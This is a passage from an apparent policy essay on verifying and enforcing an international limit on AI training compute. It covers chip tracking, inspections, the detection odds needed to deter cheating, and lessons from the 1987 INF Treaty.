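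Better methods would gradually weaken the limit. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁴ calculations could achieve in four years what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today, nearly four times the computing that went into GPT-4. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. That ban is probably necessary for the limit to last, but it is much harder to enforce than the limit itself, and governments that value AI research for medicine or defence would be reluctant to accept it.

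#### Verification

Three kinds of checks could support each other. Governments could track the best chips from the few factories that make them to the buildings where companies install them. Satellites and electricity records could reveal large undeclared data centres. Inspectors could visit declared sites, examine records of how the chips had been used and interview staff.

The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable these checks must be. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. If discovery leads the other country to race as well, cheating has a lower expected payoff than restraint once the chance of discovery exceeds 50%. If successful cheating brings lasting dominance and is worth 10 instead of 4, that chance has to exceed 87.5%. Three independent checks that each detect cheating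 60% of the time would together detect it about 94% of the time. In practice the checks wouldn't be fully independent, since a state that can hide its chips from inspectors can probably also falsify its electricity records.

Discovery also has to come in time. A check that takes a year is useless against a secret project that needs six months.

#### A response to cheating

The mildest response to a violation is to end the agreement and resume one's own work. This threat is credible because it is easy to carry out, but doing so restarts the race, possibly with the country that cheated ahead. MIRI's draft allows stronger measures, including sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, force. It would apply some of them even to countries that never signed, so the agreement keeps much of the danger of war that critics see in deterrence by sabotage. But agreed limits and inspections would give governments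 better evidence before they acted.

MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. That is still true after Shenzhen. Washington has explicitly avoided committing to a slowdown, and the draft demands far more than that.

### A nuclear treaty between rivals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks without trusting each other. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

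Each side declared where its missiles were, let the other's inspectors check the numbers, and destroyed the missiles in front of them. The inspectors could return at short notice. The Americans also kept a permanent team outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, because the factory made a legal long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. The team could X-ray containers leaving the plant to tell the two missiles apart. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah.

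The Baruch Plan had failed over the order of the steps. The two sides solved this problem by disarming and inspecting together over several years, so neither had to expose itself first. But the treaty covered only a small part of their arsenals, and each kept more than enough weapons to deter an attack. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would require both countries to give up what might be the most powerful technology ever built.

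The treaty also shows how slowly governments may deal with cheating. Inspections under it ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, but the United States didn't leave the treaty until 2019. During a fast take-off in AI research, a dispute of that length would far outlast the race.

### Why AI is harder to verify

An inspector can confirm that a missile is gone by watching it burn, but watching someone delete a model proves very little, because a copy may exist on a few drives in another building. If a company has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

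Inspectors at Votkinsk could use X-rays to tell the two missiles apart. AI inspectors would need access to records of the calculations themselves to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary business. Those records might expose commercial secrets, private conversations or military work, and a state could use the inspections to steal the model. Engineers are working on chips and monitoring devices that could confirm that a computation obeyed the rules without revealing its content, but Adler considers this field badly understudied.

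AI development also involves more people outside government. The Soviet state owned its missiles and knew how many it had, but neither Washington nor Beijing automatically knows what every laboratory has trained. Each would have to monitor its own companies before it could make a reliable promise to the other. Embedded evaluators and compulsory incident reports would help them do this even without a treaty.

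Large training runs are easier to inspect in one respect, because they need many advanced chips and only a few factories can make the best ones. This advantage may not last, because China is trying to build its own supply, although Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind. Foreign suppliers cannot count the chips China makes for itself, so a later agreement would depend more on inspectors inside Chinese factories.
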